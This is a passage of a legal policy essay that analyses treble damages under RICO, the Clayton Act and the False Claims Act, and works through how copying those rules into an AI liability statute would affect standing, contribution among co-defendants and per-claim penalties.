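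The change addressed the largest group of cases in the ABA's count but not the next largest, ordinary business fraud. The scope of the remedy is still disputed. A truck driver took a hemp-based product for pain after its maker told him it contained no THC, the intoxicating substance in cannabis. He then failed a drug test and lost his job. In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in his case that a plaintiff may seek treble damages for a business or property loss even if it resulted from a personal injury, according to SCOTUSblog's *Medical Marijuana, Inc. v. Horn*. The statute still does not cover the pain itself. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Too RICO for My Blood* (2025), the dissenters feared a flood of personal injury suits, while the majority expected RICO's other requirements to limit them.

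An AI company that repeatedly lied to customers about its product's safety could in principle already face a civil RICO claim from someone who lost money as a result. A legislature writing a new multiplier for AI could easily repeat RICO's history if it trebled damages for any existing offense that involved an AI system. A supplier in a dispute over invoices prepared by a chatbot would then have good reason to sue under the new statute. Trebling damages only for breaches of specific safety duties would exclude most of those disputes. If the legislature later had to exclude a category of claims, it would probably do better to define the category by the defendant's conduct, as the 1995 law did, because plaintiffs can relabel a claim much more easily than they can change the facts.

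## Who is allowed to collect treble damages?

Read literally, section 4 of the Clayton Act and the matching clause in RICO let many people sue. When a cartel raises the price of steel, carmakers and car buyers pay more, some dealers close, and cafés near those dealers lose customers. Judges cannot award a lower multiple for weaker claims, so they have limited which plaintiffs may seek treble damages.

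### The wrong kind of loss

An antitrust plaintiff can collect treble damages only for a loss that results from whatever made the defendant's conduct illegal. This rule comes from a suit against Brunswick, one of the two largest American makers of bowling equipment. Brunswick had sold lanes and pinsetters on credit during a bowling boom in the 1950s. When the boom ended, many bowling centers could not pay, and Brunswick took over 222 of them in seven years. Rival centers in three towns sued, arguing that Brunswick was so much larger than its competitors that these acquisitions violated the Clayton Act's ban on mergers that may substantially lessen competition. As damages, they claimed the extra profits they would have made if Brunswick had let the failing centers close. The jury awarded $2,358,030. After trebling and a correction, the judgment came to about $6.6 million, plus costs and fees.

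The Supreme Court overturned the award. In *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, Inc.* (1977), Justice Thurgood Marshall observed that the rivals were really complaining about having to compete. They would have lost the same profits if the failing centers had found new loans or a small buyer, both of which would have been legal. He held that plaintiffs must prove "antitrust injury," meaning "injury of the type the antitrust laws were intended to prevent." A buyer who pays a cartel's price has suffered that type of injury. Marshall added that Congress could make every loss from an unlawful merger recoverable, but would have to say so clearly.

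RICO has no equivalent rule. The Court refused to create one in *Sedima*, when it rejected the idea of a separate "racketeering injury."

### Losses too far from the violation

A plaintiff can suffer the right kind of loss and still be denied treble damages because the loss is too remote from the violation. In *Associated General Contractors of California, Inc. v. California State Council of Carpenters* (1983), a union claimed that an association of builders had pressured landowners and contractors to give work to nonunion firms. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the union could not recover treble damages, even if the association had meant to harm it. LexPlug's summary of the case lists factors that courts must weigh, including how direct the injury was, how speculative the damages are, and whether more direct victims exist. Courts also consider whether several plaintiffs might collect for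 the same loss, and whether the plaintiff bought or competed in the affected market.

Nearly all of these weighed against the union. It neither bought nor sold construction work, and its losses depended on how much business unionized contractors had lost. The landowners and contractors whom the association had pressured could sue for themselves.

Weighing so many factors lets judges adapt to unusual cases, but it makes results hard to predict. The Court has adopted a much simpler rule for overcharged buyers.

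### Buyers further down the supply chain

In the adhesive example from the previous section, three manufacturers overcharged a furniture company by $2 million. Suppose the company then raised its own prices, so that the hotels that bought its furniture bore $1.5 million of the overcharge. (The figures ignore any sales the company lost by raising its prices.) The manufacturers' total bill depends on who may sue and for how much:

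| Rule | Furniture company receives | Hotels receive | Manufacturers pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company recovers the full overcharge, and hotels recover what reached them | $6 million | $4.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Each recovers only for the part it bore | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | $6 million |
| Only the direct buyer recovers | $6 million | nothing | $6 million |

Under the first rule, the manufacturers pay twice for the $1.5 million that the company passed on to the hotels. If it had passed on the whole overcharge, the manufacturers would owe $12 million, or six times the loss.

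Federal law follows the third rule, which the Court established in two steps. In *Hanover Shoe v. United Shoe Machinery* (1968), a shoe manufacturer sued the company that supplied its machines. The supplier argued that the manufacturer had passed the overcharge on to shoe buyers. The Court rejected this defense in most cases because tracing an overcharge through another company's prices would make trials too complicated. It also feared that the supplier would keep its illegal profit, since each shoe buyer had too little at stake to sue.

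In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977), the State of Illinois and 700 local governments claimed that makers of concrete block had fixed prices, costing them more than $3 million. The governments were indirect buyers. The makers sold block to masonry contractors, who worked for general contractors, who sold finished buildings to the governments. Justice Byron White held that if defendants could not argue that direct buyers had passed on an overcharge, indirect buyers could not use that argument to recover it. Otherwise both the contractors and the governments could recover the same overcharge.

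The facts also showed how hard the tracing would have been. Only about 7 percent of the governments could say what the block in their buildings had cost. In the one example the Court received, block made up less than half of 1 percent of the project's cost. To find the governments' loss, a court would have had to work out how two layers of contractors would have bid if block had been slightly cheaper.

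White admitted that the rule denies damages to buyers who may have suffered real losses. In the example, the hotels lose $1.5 million and receive nothing, while the furniture company loses $500,000 and receives $6 million. He thought that one plaintiff with a large claim would enforce the law better than many plaintiffs with small ones. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that companies have little reason to sue their suppliers when they can pass on most of an overcharge. Trebling the full overcharge weakens this objection, because the furniture company can win 12 times what it lost. But it may still hesitate to sue the only companies that make its adhesive, and White conceded that fear of upsetting suppliers stops some direct buyers from suing.

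The exceptions are narrow. An indirect buyer may be able to sue if it had already agreed to buy a fixed quantity at the seller's cost plus a markup, because the overcharge is then clearly passed on to it. It may also be able to sue if it owns or controls the direct buyer. The U.S. Department of Justice has opposed an exception even where a regulation or contract requires a company to pass on all of its costs. The Court likewise declined to make an exception for gas utilities in *Kansas v. UtiliCorp United* (1990). Many states now let indirect buyers recover under state law.

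Online marketplaces have made it harder to say who the direct buyer is. Independent developers write most of the apps in Apple's App Store and set their own prices, and Apple keeps 30 percent of each sale. Four iPhone owners claimed that Apple's monopoly had made apps more expensive. As Frost Brown Todd's *iPhone users have standing to sue Apple for alleged monopolization* explains, Apple argued that consumers could sue only the party that set the retail price. According to SCOTUSblog's *Apple Inc. v. Pepper*, the Court ruled 5–4 for the owners in 2019 because they had bought the apps directly from Apple.

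Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in dissent that the owners' losses still depended on developers passing Apple's commission on to them. He thought Apple could escape the ruling by having customers pay the developers, who would then send Apple its share. A rule that depends on who receives the payment is easy to apply, but companies can arrange payments to avoid it.

### Direct victims under RICO

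In *Holmes v. Securities Investor Protection Corporation* (1992), the Supreme Court read RICO's phrase "by reason of" as narrowly as it had in antitrust law, because Congress had copied the words after courts had already given them that meaning. The plaintiff, which protects customers when brokerage firms fail, had paid out nearly $13 million after an alleged stock fraud left two firms unable to meet their obligations. The Court held that the customers' losses were too remote from the fraud, because the fraud had hurt them only by first ruining the firms.

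*Holmes* requires "some direct relation between the injury asserted and the injurious conduct alleged." The Court took its three reasons from *Associated General Contractors*: remote losses are harder to separate from losses with other causes, courts would need complicated rules to stop several people from recovering for the same harm if remote victims could sue, and direct victims can usually be expected to sue.

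Three later cases show how the test works. In *Anza v. Ideal Steel Supply* (2006), a steel store allegedly cheated New York State out of sales tax and used the savings to undercut a rival. The Court rejected the rival's main claim because the state was the direct victim and the store could have cut its prices for many other reasons.

The rivals won in *Bridge v. Phoenix Bond & Indemnity* (2008). Cook County, Illinois, auctioned the rights to collect overdue property taxes and divided them among tied bidders. Some bidders allegedly used hidden agents to get more than their share and lied to the county about it. The Court let other bidders sue, even though nobody had lied to them, because any extra share the cheats got came out of the honest bidders' shares and nobody had suffered a more direct loss.

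*Hemi Group v. City of New York* (2010) concerned an online cigarette seller that failed to report its customers to the state. New York City said it needed those reports to collect its own cigarette tax. The Court ruled against the city because the customers had decided not to pay the tax. It didn't matter that the seller could have foreseen this. The test therefore favors defendants whenever someone else's independent decision comes between the violation and the loss.

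### "Business or property"

In antitrust cases, the phrase "business or property" excludes very little because, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh has remarked, "anticompetitive acts break laws, not legs." The Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that a consumer who overpays has lost money, which counts as property.

The phrase "business or property" matters more under RICO because racketeering can involve physical violence. Before 2025, three federal appeals courts had barred claims for any economic loss that resulted from a personal injury, and two had allowed them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Medical Marijuana, Inc. v. Horn* resolved the conflict by holding that plaintiffs can recover for a loss of business or property even if a personal injury caused it. She gave the example of a gas station owner beaten in a robbery. He cannot recover for his pain, but if his injuries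 force him to close the station, he can recover for the lost business.

The decision was narrower than this example suggests. Barrett did not decide whether losing a job counts as an injury to "business," or what counts as an injury to "property." She warned that lost wages and medical bills might not always qualify. Justice Clarence Thomas complained in dissent that the Court had defined "injured" but avoided the harder question of what must be injured.

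The truck driver who brought the case could still lose under the directness test. He argues that a false label led him to drink the product, and that his employer then decided to fire him because of a random drug test. His own lawyer conceded that he faced a heavy burden.

### What a copied clause would do in AI cases

A legislature that copied this wording into an AI statute would exclude the harms it probably cares about most. In Weil's clinical trial example, participants could not collect treble damages for their injuries, and neither could the family of a participant who died collect them for the death. A participant who had to close her shop could claim for the lost business. The drug company's investors would have lost property but would have trouble showing that the loss was direct.

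The directness test would cause more trouble when someone misuses a model. Suppose a developer skips a safety test that the statute requires, and a criminal then uses its model to write malware that shuts down a hospital. The hospital has suffered a business loss, but the criminal's decision came between the developer's violation and that loss. A court that followed *Hemi* would probably reject the hospital's claim, even if the misuse was easy to foresee. If the developer had instead faked its test results to win a government contract, a losing bidder would resemble the honest bidders in *Bridge* and might well collect treble damages. Compensating the bidder but not the hospital would be a strange result for an AI safety law.

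*Brunswick* raises a different difficulty. The merger law in that case was precautionary, since it banned acquisitions that *may* reduce competition, and most AI safety duties would be precautionary too. Suppose a developer releases a model without a required test for hacking ability, and the model gives a shopkeeper bad tax advice. If the developer had run the test first, the model would not have been available that week and the shopkeeper would have kept her money. But her loss is unrelated to the reason for requiring the test.

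A legislature could change each of these results, and the result for a bank that repays defrauded customers, with a few words:

| Plaintiff | Likely result under a copied clause | Wording that would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial participant injured by the drug | no treble damages for the injury itself | "injured in person, business or property, including by death" |
| Hospital attacked with the model's help | loss probably too indirect | "even if another person's foreseeable misuse of the system contributed to the injury" |
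| Shopkeeper given bad tax advice | no recovery if courts follow *Brunswick* | "any loss caused by the violation, whether or not the duty was meant to prevent it" |
| Bank that repaid customers after a fraud carried out with the model | loss probably too indirect, as in *Holmes* | "a person who has repaid the victim may recover in the victim's place" |

A statute meant to cover physical harm needs the first change. It should also specify who may sue after a death, such as the estate or close relatives. The direct-buyer rule would matter little in these cases because two injured patients, unlike the furniture company and the hotels, are not competing for the same money.

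The second change is worth making but harder to limit. If foreseeable misuse is enough to support a claim, the hospital's suppliers and landlord may also sue, and a large attack could produce thousands of trebled claims for lost business. A legislature could restrict these claims to people who were physically injured and organizations whose own systems the attacker damaged.

The wording for the shopkeeper would probably be a mistake, because it would treble ordinary losses unrelated to the safety duty. The wording for the bank is safer if customers cannot also collect for money the bank has already returned. Otherwise, the developer could pay treble damages twice for one theft.

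## Who pays when several defendants caused the harm?

Antitrust conspirators are jointly and severally liable, so the plaintiff can collect the whole trebled award from any one of them. If three companies fix prices and cost a buyer $100 million, the buyer can demand $300 million from the smallest of the three. That company has no right of contribution under federal antitrust law, so it cannot make the other two reimburse it. AI products usually involve several companies too, and those companies differ far more in wealth than most cartel members do.

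### The concrete makers

In 1975 a New Orleans construction company sued Texas Industries, which had sold it concrete, for conspiring to raise prices. It sued no other producer. During the case, Texas Industries learned which three rivals the buyer suspected and asked the court to make them pay part of any damages. A grand jury had indicted all four companies or their predecessors in 1973, and each had pleaded no contest.

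In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to let antitrust defendants seek contribution from one another. Chief Justice Warren Burger found no mention of contribution in the antitrust statutes or the debates over them. He reasoned that Congress had trebled damages to punish and deter, which did not suggest that it wanted to reduce wrongdoers' liability.

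Texas Industries also argued that judges could create a right to contribution, as they had created much of antitrust law. Burger replied that Congress had given judges this freedom only in deciding what counts as a violation, which the Sherman Act defines in sweeping terms. The Act's remedies are detailed, and in 90 years Congress had not added contribution to them. He took no position on whether contribution was a good idea. The answer depended on its effects across all of antitrust law, which he thought Congress could investigate but a court hearing one lawsuit could not.

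The decision matters to anyone drafting a federal AI statute, because federal courts would probably not allow contribution if the statute didn't mention it. State courts might allow it even then. By 1981, 39 states and the District of Columbia had some form of contribution in ordinary injury cases.

In the decision below, *Wilson P. Abraham Construction Corp. v. Texas Industries, Inc*, Judge Morgan agreed that deliberate violators should get no contribution, but would have let unintentional violators seek it. He traced the traditional ban to the idea that courts should not spend limited resources on a party whose claim rests on its own deliberate wrong. That reason has little force against a company that made an honest mistake, as many defendants in AI cases will have done.

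### Subtracting a settlement

When one defendant settles, the others get credit for what it paid. Suppose one of the three companies pays the buyer $30 million to settle its part of the $100 million claim. What the other two owe depends on when the court subtracts the payment:

| Order | Calculation | Other two owe | Buyer's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After trebling | (3 × $100 million) − $30 million | $270 million | $300 million |
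| Before trebling | 3 × ($100 million − $30 million) | $210 million | $240 million |

When some defendants settle, federal courts treble the damages before subtracting the settlements. A trial judge used the opposite order when Hydrolevel, a small manufacturer, sued the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The jury put the damages at $3.3 million, and other defendants had already settled for $800,000. The judge trebled the remaining $2.5 million and entered judgment for $7.5 million. In 1980 the appeals court held that trebling comes first, which gives $9.1 million on the jury's figure.

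The appeals court pointed out that the Clayton Act entitles the plaintiff to three times its whole loss, and that a smaller total would weaken the incentive to sue. Its best argument was that if courts subtracted settlements before trebling, each dollar the plaintiff accepted from one defendant would reduce the judgment against the others by three dollars. The buyer in the example would give up $90 million to get $30 million, so it would turn down most early offers.

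### The pressure on the last defendant

Subtracting settlements after trebling protects the plaintiff, but it makes the remaining defendants liable for whatever an early settler avoided. Suppose the three companies, A, B and C, have 50, 30 and 20 percent of sales. A settles for $30 million and C for $50 million. B now faces a judgment for the remaining $220 million of the trebled loss, although its own share is only $90 million. If B thinks it has a 30 percent chance of losing, its expected loss is $66 million instead of $27 million. B could reasonably settle for more than twice what its own sales would justify, even if it believes it is innocent.

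Plaintiffs' lawyers exploit this with a tactic known as whipsawing. One of them, Stephen Susman, told a Senate committee in 1982 that plaintiffs settle for small amounts at first and larger ones later.

Companies respond by signing judgment-sharing agreements, which set how they will divide any judgment. Kocoras (1995), in *In re Brand Name Prescription Drugs Antitrust Litigation*, described one that drug manufacturers and wholesalers had signed the previous October. The manufacturers divided their liability mainly by market share. They capped the wholesalers' liability at $1 million and promised to pay the first $9 million of the wholesalers' legal costs.

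The important clause let any company settle whenever it liked, but the company still owed the others its share of a later judgment unless the plaintiffs agreed not to collect that share from them. In the example, A could no longer end its liability just by settling for $30 million. Unless the buyer gave up A's half of the trebled judgment, worth $150 million, A would still have to contribute. The buyer would therefore want far more than $30 million from A, and B would be in much less danger.

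The plaintiffs in the drug case objected that the agreement insured the companies against their own future violations. Kocoras disagreed, because the money would come from other companies accused of taking part, not from an outsider.

A later challenge by chicken buyers also failed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois upheld a judgment-sharing agreement among 14 defendants in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2022). Judge Thomas Durkin reasoned that the agreement could not take away the buyers' rights, since they could refuse to settle and pursue every defendant for the full amount at trial. That is legally correct, but most plaintiffs want to settle, and Durkin accepted that such agreements may make it harder for them to get good terms. In January 2024, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Orrick's *Antitrust Judgment-Sharing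 Agreements Remain Viable (For Now) After Supreme Court Denies Certiorari* (2024). Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025) reports that courts have generally upheld agreements to split a judgment proportionately, but do not let co-defendants indemnify each other.

So antitrust defendants can get by contract much of the right to contribution that *Texas Industries* denied them. But the contract binds only the companies that sign it, and they may be unable to collect the share of one that goes bankrupt.

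### Does contribution weaken deterrence?

*Contribution among Antitrust Defendants* (Easterbrook, Landes and Posner, 1980) defended the existing rule against contribution on economic grounds. A company deciding whether to join a cartel cares about its expected liability. Suppose two identical companies would cause a $100 million loss, and the buyer is equally likely to collect the trebled damages of $300 million from either. Each expects to pay $150 million if caught. Contribution would make each pay exactly $150 million, leaving the average unchanged, but courts would have to resolve a second dispute over how to divide the bill. If managers dislike gambling, the chance of paying everything deters them more than the certainty of paying half. Opponents of contribution in *Texas Industries* compared joining a cartel under the existing rule to Russian roulette.

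The argument depends largely on the companies being alike. Suppose instead that one has 90 percent of sales and plenty of cash, while the other has 10 percent and little cash. The buyer will probably collect everything from the large company, which pays $300 million rather than its $270 million share. The small company pays nothing, so the threat of treble damages barely deters it. Alternatively, a buyer that depends on the large company for supplies could sue only the small one. Liability does not follow fault in either case, and companies that can predict whom the buyer will choose do not face a random risk.

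Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell compared the two rules in *Contribution and Claim Reduction Among Antitrust Defendants* (1981). The Antitrust Modernization Commission's *Civil and Criminal Remedies* (2007) relied on their article for the point that sharing liability helps ensure that every defendant faces an appropriate deterrent. Congress had created the commission to review the antitrust laws, and it called the current rules "fundamentally unfair." It recommended two changes:

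- When a defendant settles, the court would reduce the plaintiff's claim by the amount of the settlement or by that defendant's trebled share, whichever is greater.
- Defendants who did not settle could claim contribution from one another, but not from those who had settled.

If A alone settles for $30 million, the first change leaves B and C owing $150 million instead of $270 million. The buyer then receives $180 million in total instead of $300 million, and so bears the loss from settling for too little. The second change does not reduce the buyer's total. Easterbrook and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that allowing contribution only among defendants who do not settle leaves the incentives to settle unchanged, and they saw some appeal in that rule.

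Two commissioners rejected the second change. Dennis Carlton thought contribution claims would waste the courts' time, and Deborah Garza thought the existing rule destabilizes cartels and discourages companies from forming them. A witness in the Antitrust Modernization Commission's *Civil Remedies* (2005) saw merit in reform but thought too little was known to risk weakening deterrence. In the 1980s, the U.S. Department of Justice supported a similar reduction in plaintiffs' claims, expecting it to eliminate most whipsawing. Congress has not adopted either change, though it has limited joint liability for conspirators who cooperate with prosecutors.

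The commission also reported that companies do not seem to think about joint liability or contribution until someone has sued them. If this is true, deterrence is a weak argument both for the existing rule and for allowing contribution. The remaining issue is mostly fairness among defendants, and cartel members have a poor claim to sympathy. AI companies are much more likely to consider who would pay for an accident, because they choose their business partners openly and have lawyers draft the contracts.

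### A chain of AI companies

Suppose a large developer trains a general-purpose model. A small company fine-tunes it (trains it further on specialized data) to recommend drug doses, and a hospital group deploys it. The system recommends dangerous doses, and patients suffer $100 million in losses. A statute trebles their damages, and a court finds the developer 10 percent at fault, the fine-tuner 70 percent and the hospital group 20 percent. The developer has billions of dollars, the fine-tuner has $5 million and the hospital group has $80 million.

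The patients would probably sue all three. They would have good reason to settle cheaply with the fine-tuner in return for its emails and its engineers' testimony, and then pursue the developer for the rest. If they never settle, the outcomes are as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Rule | Developer pays | Fine-tuner pays | Hospital group pays | Patients receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
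| Joint liability, no contribution, patients collect from the developer | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Joint liability with contribution | 235 | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Each pays only its own share | 30 | 5 | 60 | 95 |
| Joint liability with contribution for the original loss, own share only for the extra $200 million | 95 | 5 | 60 | 160 |

Contribution gives the developer only limited help because the company most at fault cannot pay. Abolishing joint liability leaves the patients worse off, since they receive $95 million, which is less than they lost, even though the statute provides for treble damages.

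The last row is a compromise that a legislature could enact. The patients recover their full loss as long as one defendant is solvent, and each company pays the punitive part only for its own fault. But most of the extra $200 million can't be collected because the fine-tuner's assets are gone. A developer could take advantage of this by leaving its riskiest products to partners with no money. A legislature could respond by keeping joint liability for the entire award where the developer knew, or plainly should have known, that its partner was unsafe.

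The rules also affect whom a developer is willing to supply. Suppose the fine-tuner pays $200,000 a year for the model, and the chance of this accident is 1 in 1,000 each year. Without contribution, the developer's expected liability is $300,000 a year, more than the fine-tuner pays. The developer would refuse the sale, raise the price or insist on controlling how the fine-tuner uses the model.

A right of contribution would not make the sale worthwhile for the developer, since its expected liability would still be $235,000. If the fine-tuner could pay its own $210 million share, contribution would reduce the developer's expected cost to $30,000. Contribution would therefore mainly encourage sales to large customers. Joint liability for the trebled amount, combined with the customer's lack of money, discourages sales to small ones. Under the compromise, the developer's expected cost is $95,000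 and the sale goes ahead.

Some refused sales would be good, since a developer ought to hesitate before supplying a reckless customer. But the expected harm in this example is only $100,000 a year, half of what the customer will pay, so blocking the sale probably does more harm than good. It would also favor large developers that can build the dosing product themselves.

These sums assume strict liability. Under negligence, a careful developer could supply small firms without taking on their liabilities. If only one of several parties to an ordinary accident was negligent, that party owes the full damages, according to a Federal Trade Commission working paper.

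Dividing the damages would be harder than in a cartel case. The commission proposed using market share for most antitrust cases because it is fairly easy to measure, but a developer, a fine-tuner and a hospital group do different jobs in different markets. A judge would have to compare a missing safety test with a badly chosen dataset and an ignored warning. The companies could instead agree on percentages in their supply contracts, and a statute should make clear whether courts will enforce them. Even if courts did, the fine-tuner's promise to reimburse the developer would be worth at most $5 million unless someone else guaranteed it.

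## How does the False Claims Act combine treble damages with penalties?

Under the False Claims Act, a company that defrauds the federal government owes three times the government's loss, plus a civil penalty for every false claim. It owes the penalties even if the government lost almost nothing, whereas antitrust and RICO plaintiffs receive no damages unless they can prove a loss. In some False Claims Act cases, the penalties make up nearly the whole judgment.

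### What a defendant owes

The Act covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government, or causes someone else to submit one. It also covers people who lie to avoid paying the government, such as importers who understate the customs duties they owe. A defendant acts knowingly if it knew the truth, deliberately avoided learning it or recklessly disregarded it. The falsehood must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the government's decision to pay.

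The U.S. Code's *False Claims Act* (2020) sets a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000 per claim, adjusted for inflation, "plus 3 times the amount of damages which the Government sustains." A defendant that promptly reports its own violation and cooperates may owe as little as double damages. Sidley's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025) reports that the penalty range rose in July 2025 to between $14,308 and $28,619, and ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026) gives the same figures for mid-2026. The judge chooses the penalty within that range.

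Suppose three contractors each overcharge the government by $1 million, but send their bills in different ways. At the minimum penalty, they would owe:

| How the contractor bills | Treble damages | Penalties | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 invoice, inflated by $1 million | $3 million | $14,308 | $3.01 million |
| 1,000 invoices, each inflated by $1,000 | $3 million | $14.3 million | $17.3 million |
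| 100,000 invoices, each inflated by $10 | $3 million | $1.43 billion | $1.43 billion |

A person who lies a thousand times has had many chances to stop, which is some reason to punish them more than someone who lies once. But if software sends 100,000 invoices, all of them may result from a single decision to enter the wrong price.

Congress passed the Act in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army. According to the Department of Justice's *The False Claims Act* (2011), the original remedy was double damages plus a $2,000 penalty for each false claim. A note in the U.S. Code records that Congress introduced treble damages in November 1985 for false claims under Defense Department contracts, but left the penalty at $2,000. In 1986 it extended treble damages to the rest of the government and raised the penalty to between $5,000 and $10,000.

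### Repayments before judgment

Defendants often repay some of the money before judgment. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), the Supreme Court had to decide whether to subtract such payments before or after multiplying the damages. A company called United had sold electron tubes with false quality markings to Model, which put them into radio kits for the Army. The government had already recovered money from Model when it pursued United. The Act then provided for double damages, and the Court held that the damages should be doubled before the payments were subtracted.

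Antitrust courts also treble damages before subtracting settlements, as in the Hydrolevel case. Under the False Claims Act, this order also discourages defendants from cheating, waiting to see whether anyone sues, and repaying only the loss if they are about to lose. Now that the Act trebles damages, a contractor that overcharged the government by $1 million and repaid all of it the day before judgment would still owe $2 million. If the court subtracted the repayment first, the contractor would owe no damages.

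*Bornstein* also shows how much the total penalty depends on what a court counts. Model had sent the government 35 invoices for kits containing the bad tubes, and the trial judge charged United a $2,000 penalty for each, or $70,000. The appeals court counted the single subcontract and reduced the total to $2,000. The Supreme Court counted United's three shipments to Model, for a total of $6,000.

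Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *False Claims Act Penalties* quotes the Court's explanation that three separate acts by United, the supplier, would mean three penalties "even if Model," its customer, "had filed only one false claim." Under this approach, a supplier's penalties depend on its own acts, not on the number of invoices its customer sends. Justice William Rehnquist wrote separately that when the violation is making a false document, the penalties depend on the number of documents.

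### A $755 loss and a $1.18 million judgment

Penalties exceed treble damages by the widest margin when the claims are small. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology* (2021), a Florida medical practice had submitted 214 false claims to Medicare for laboratory tests. The jury found that the government had lost $755.54, which trebling raised to $2,266.62. The minimum penalty was $5,500 per claim, or $1,177,000 for all 214. The total was about $1.18 million, more than 1,500 times the loss, and treble damages made up only about 0.2 percent of it.

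The largest judgment in the Act's history, against the drug company Janssen, has a similar structure. Jessica Penelow and Christine Brancaccio accused Janssen of promoting two HIV drugs for uses that regulators had not approved. Doctors prescribed the drugs for those uses, and public health programs paid. After a six-week trial in 2024, the jury found that Janssen had caused 159,574 false claims and cost the federal government $120,004,736, or about $752 per claim.

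Quraishi's *Opinion* (2025) sets out how the trial judge turned that verdict into a judgment. He trebled the loss to $360 million and added a penalty of $8,000 per claim, which came to $1.28 billion, for a total of $1.64 billion. He chose a penalty near the middle of the older range of $5,500 to $11,000, which applied in this case. Janssen had acted deliberately for years, had settled earlier accusations about other drugs and refused to accept responsibility, but nobody had presented evidence that patients were harmed. The range limited his discretion, because even the minimum penalty would have come to $878 million, more than seven times the loss. At today's minimum, it would be about $2.3 billion.

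Janssen argued that the penalties should reflect its own conduct rather than the number of claims that doctors and insurers later submitted. Quraishi answered that the Act also covers people who cause others to submit false claims, and that Janssen had profited from the scheme. This reasoning supports holding Janssen liable more than it supports counting every claim, because the company in *Bornstein* had also caused someone else to submit claims, and the Court counted the company's own acts. It is unclear how a court would count Janssen's acts, which might be one marketing campaign or many thousands of sales visits.

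Janssen appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, objecting to the size of the penalties and the use of private plaintiffs, among other things. In August 2025 the Justice Department told the court that the trial judge had made several errors and that the case should be reconsidered, according to Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*. Law360's *Jessica Penelow, et al v. Janssen Products LP* reported that the judges seemed unsure about the evidence and the jury instructions at the March 18, 2026 hearing. The appeal was still pending after September 1, according to Crowell's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* (2026).

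### When is a penalty unconstitutional?

The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines." The Supreme Court set the modern test in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without filing the required report, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The money was lawfully his, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. The Court held, five to four, that taking the full amount would be unconstitutional because it would be grossly disproportional to the gravity of his offense. The Court extended the same limit to the states in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019).

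The medical practice in *Yates* argued that $1.18 million was grossly disproportional to a $755 loss. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the practice was the kind of defendant Congress had in mind, that the penalty per claim was the lowest Congress allowed, and that the total was high because the practice had submitted so many false claims. The court also thought that fraud harms the government beyond the money lost. In a passage Quraishi relied on, it wrote that penalties below the statutory maximum "receive a strong presumption of constitutionality."

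In *Grant ex rel. United States v. Zorn* (2024), the Eighth Circuit gave more weight to the loss. A sleep doctor had overbilled government health programs for patient visits. The loss was about $86,000 and the award about $7.6 million, nearly 90 times as much. The court found this excessive and sent the case back for a smaller award. It drew partly on Supreme Court decisions that rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the harm.

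The two decisions are hard to reconcile, since the ratio in *Yates* was far higher. The Eleventh Circuit largely deferred to Congress's judgment about the right penalty for each false claim, while the Eighth Circuit compared the award with the loss from the fraud.

A strict ratio would work badly when the loss is tiny. If the practice in *Yates* could owe no more than nine times $755, the limit would be about $6,800, or $32 per false claim, which would be little deterrent. The problem would be worse for a near miss with an AI system, where the proven loss barely reflects the danger. Ignoring the ratio, however, leaves the number of claims as the only practical limit on the penalty, and that number may depend only on how often a company bills.

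In *Browning-Ferris Industries v. Kelco Disposal* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Excessive Fines Clause does not cover punitive damages in a private suit where the government neither prosecuted the case nor had a right to a share of the money. A jury had awarded a small Vermont waste company $51,146 in compensation and $6 million in punitive damages against a larger competitor. Due process still limits such awards. The Eleventh Circuit distinguished *Yates* from *Browning-Ferris* because the federal government receives most of the money in a False Claims Act case, even when a private person runs it.

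The Excessive Fines Clause would probably not cover treble damages paid entirely to injured patients, but it would cover penalties paid to a state. Weil suggests sending part of each punitive award to an AI safety fund. If the government controlled that fund, the clause could cover those awards too. A legislature can still create such a fund, but defendants would have another ground for challenging large awards.

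### Who brings the cases?

Penelow, Brancaccio and Yates were relators, private people who sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Lawyers call these "qui tam" suits. A relator may have no losses of her own, and is often an employee who saw the fraud from inside. As Willett (2026) explains, she files the complaint under seal (secretly) and gives a copy only to the government, which has at least 60 days to investigate. If the government joins the suit, it leads. If it declines, the relator may go ahead alone, though the government can still join later if it shows good cause.

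Relators can receive up to 30 percent of the proceeds, according to National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026). For the Janssen judgment, that could be as much as $491 million if the judgment survives and the company pays it in full. Vinson & Elkins' *DOJ’s Prioritization of False Claims Act Cases Results in Settlements and Judgments* (2026) reported that relators filed a record 1,297 suits in the 2025 fiscal year. Settlements and judgments under the Act also reached a record total of more than $6.8 billion.

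This method of enforcement is being challenged as unconstitutional. Dr. Clarissa Zafirov accused several Florida medical companies of misrepresenting patients' conditions to Medicare, and the government left her to run the case. In 2024 a federal trial judge held that relators exercise so much government power that they are "officers of the United States." The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint such officers, and none of them had appointed Zafirov.

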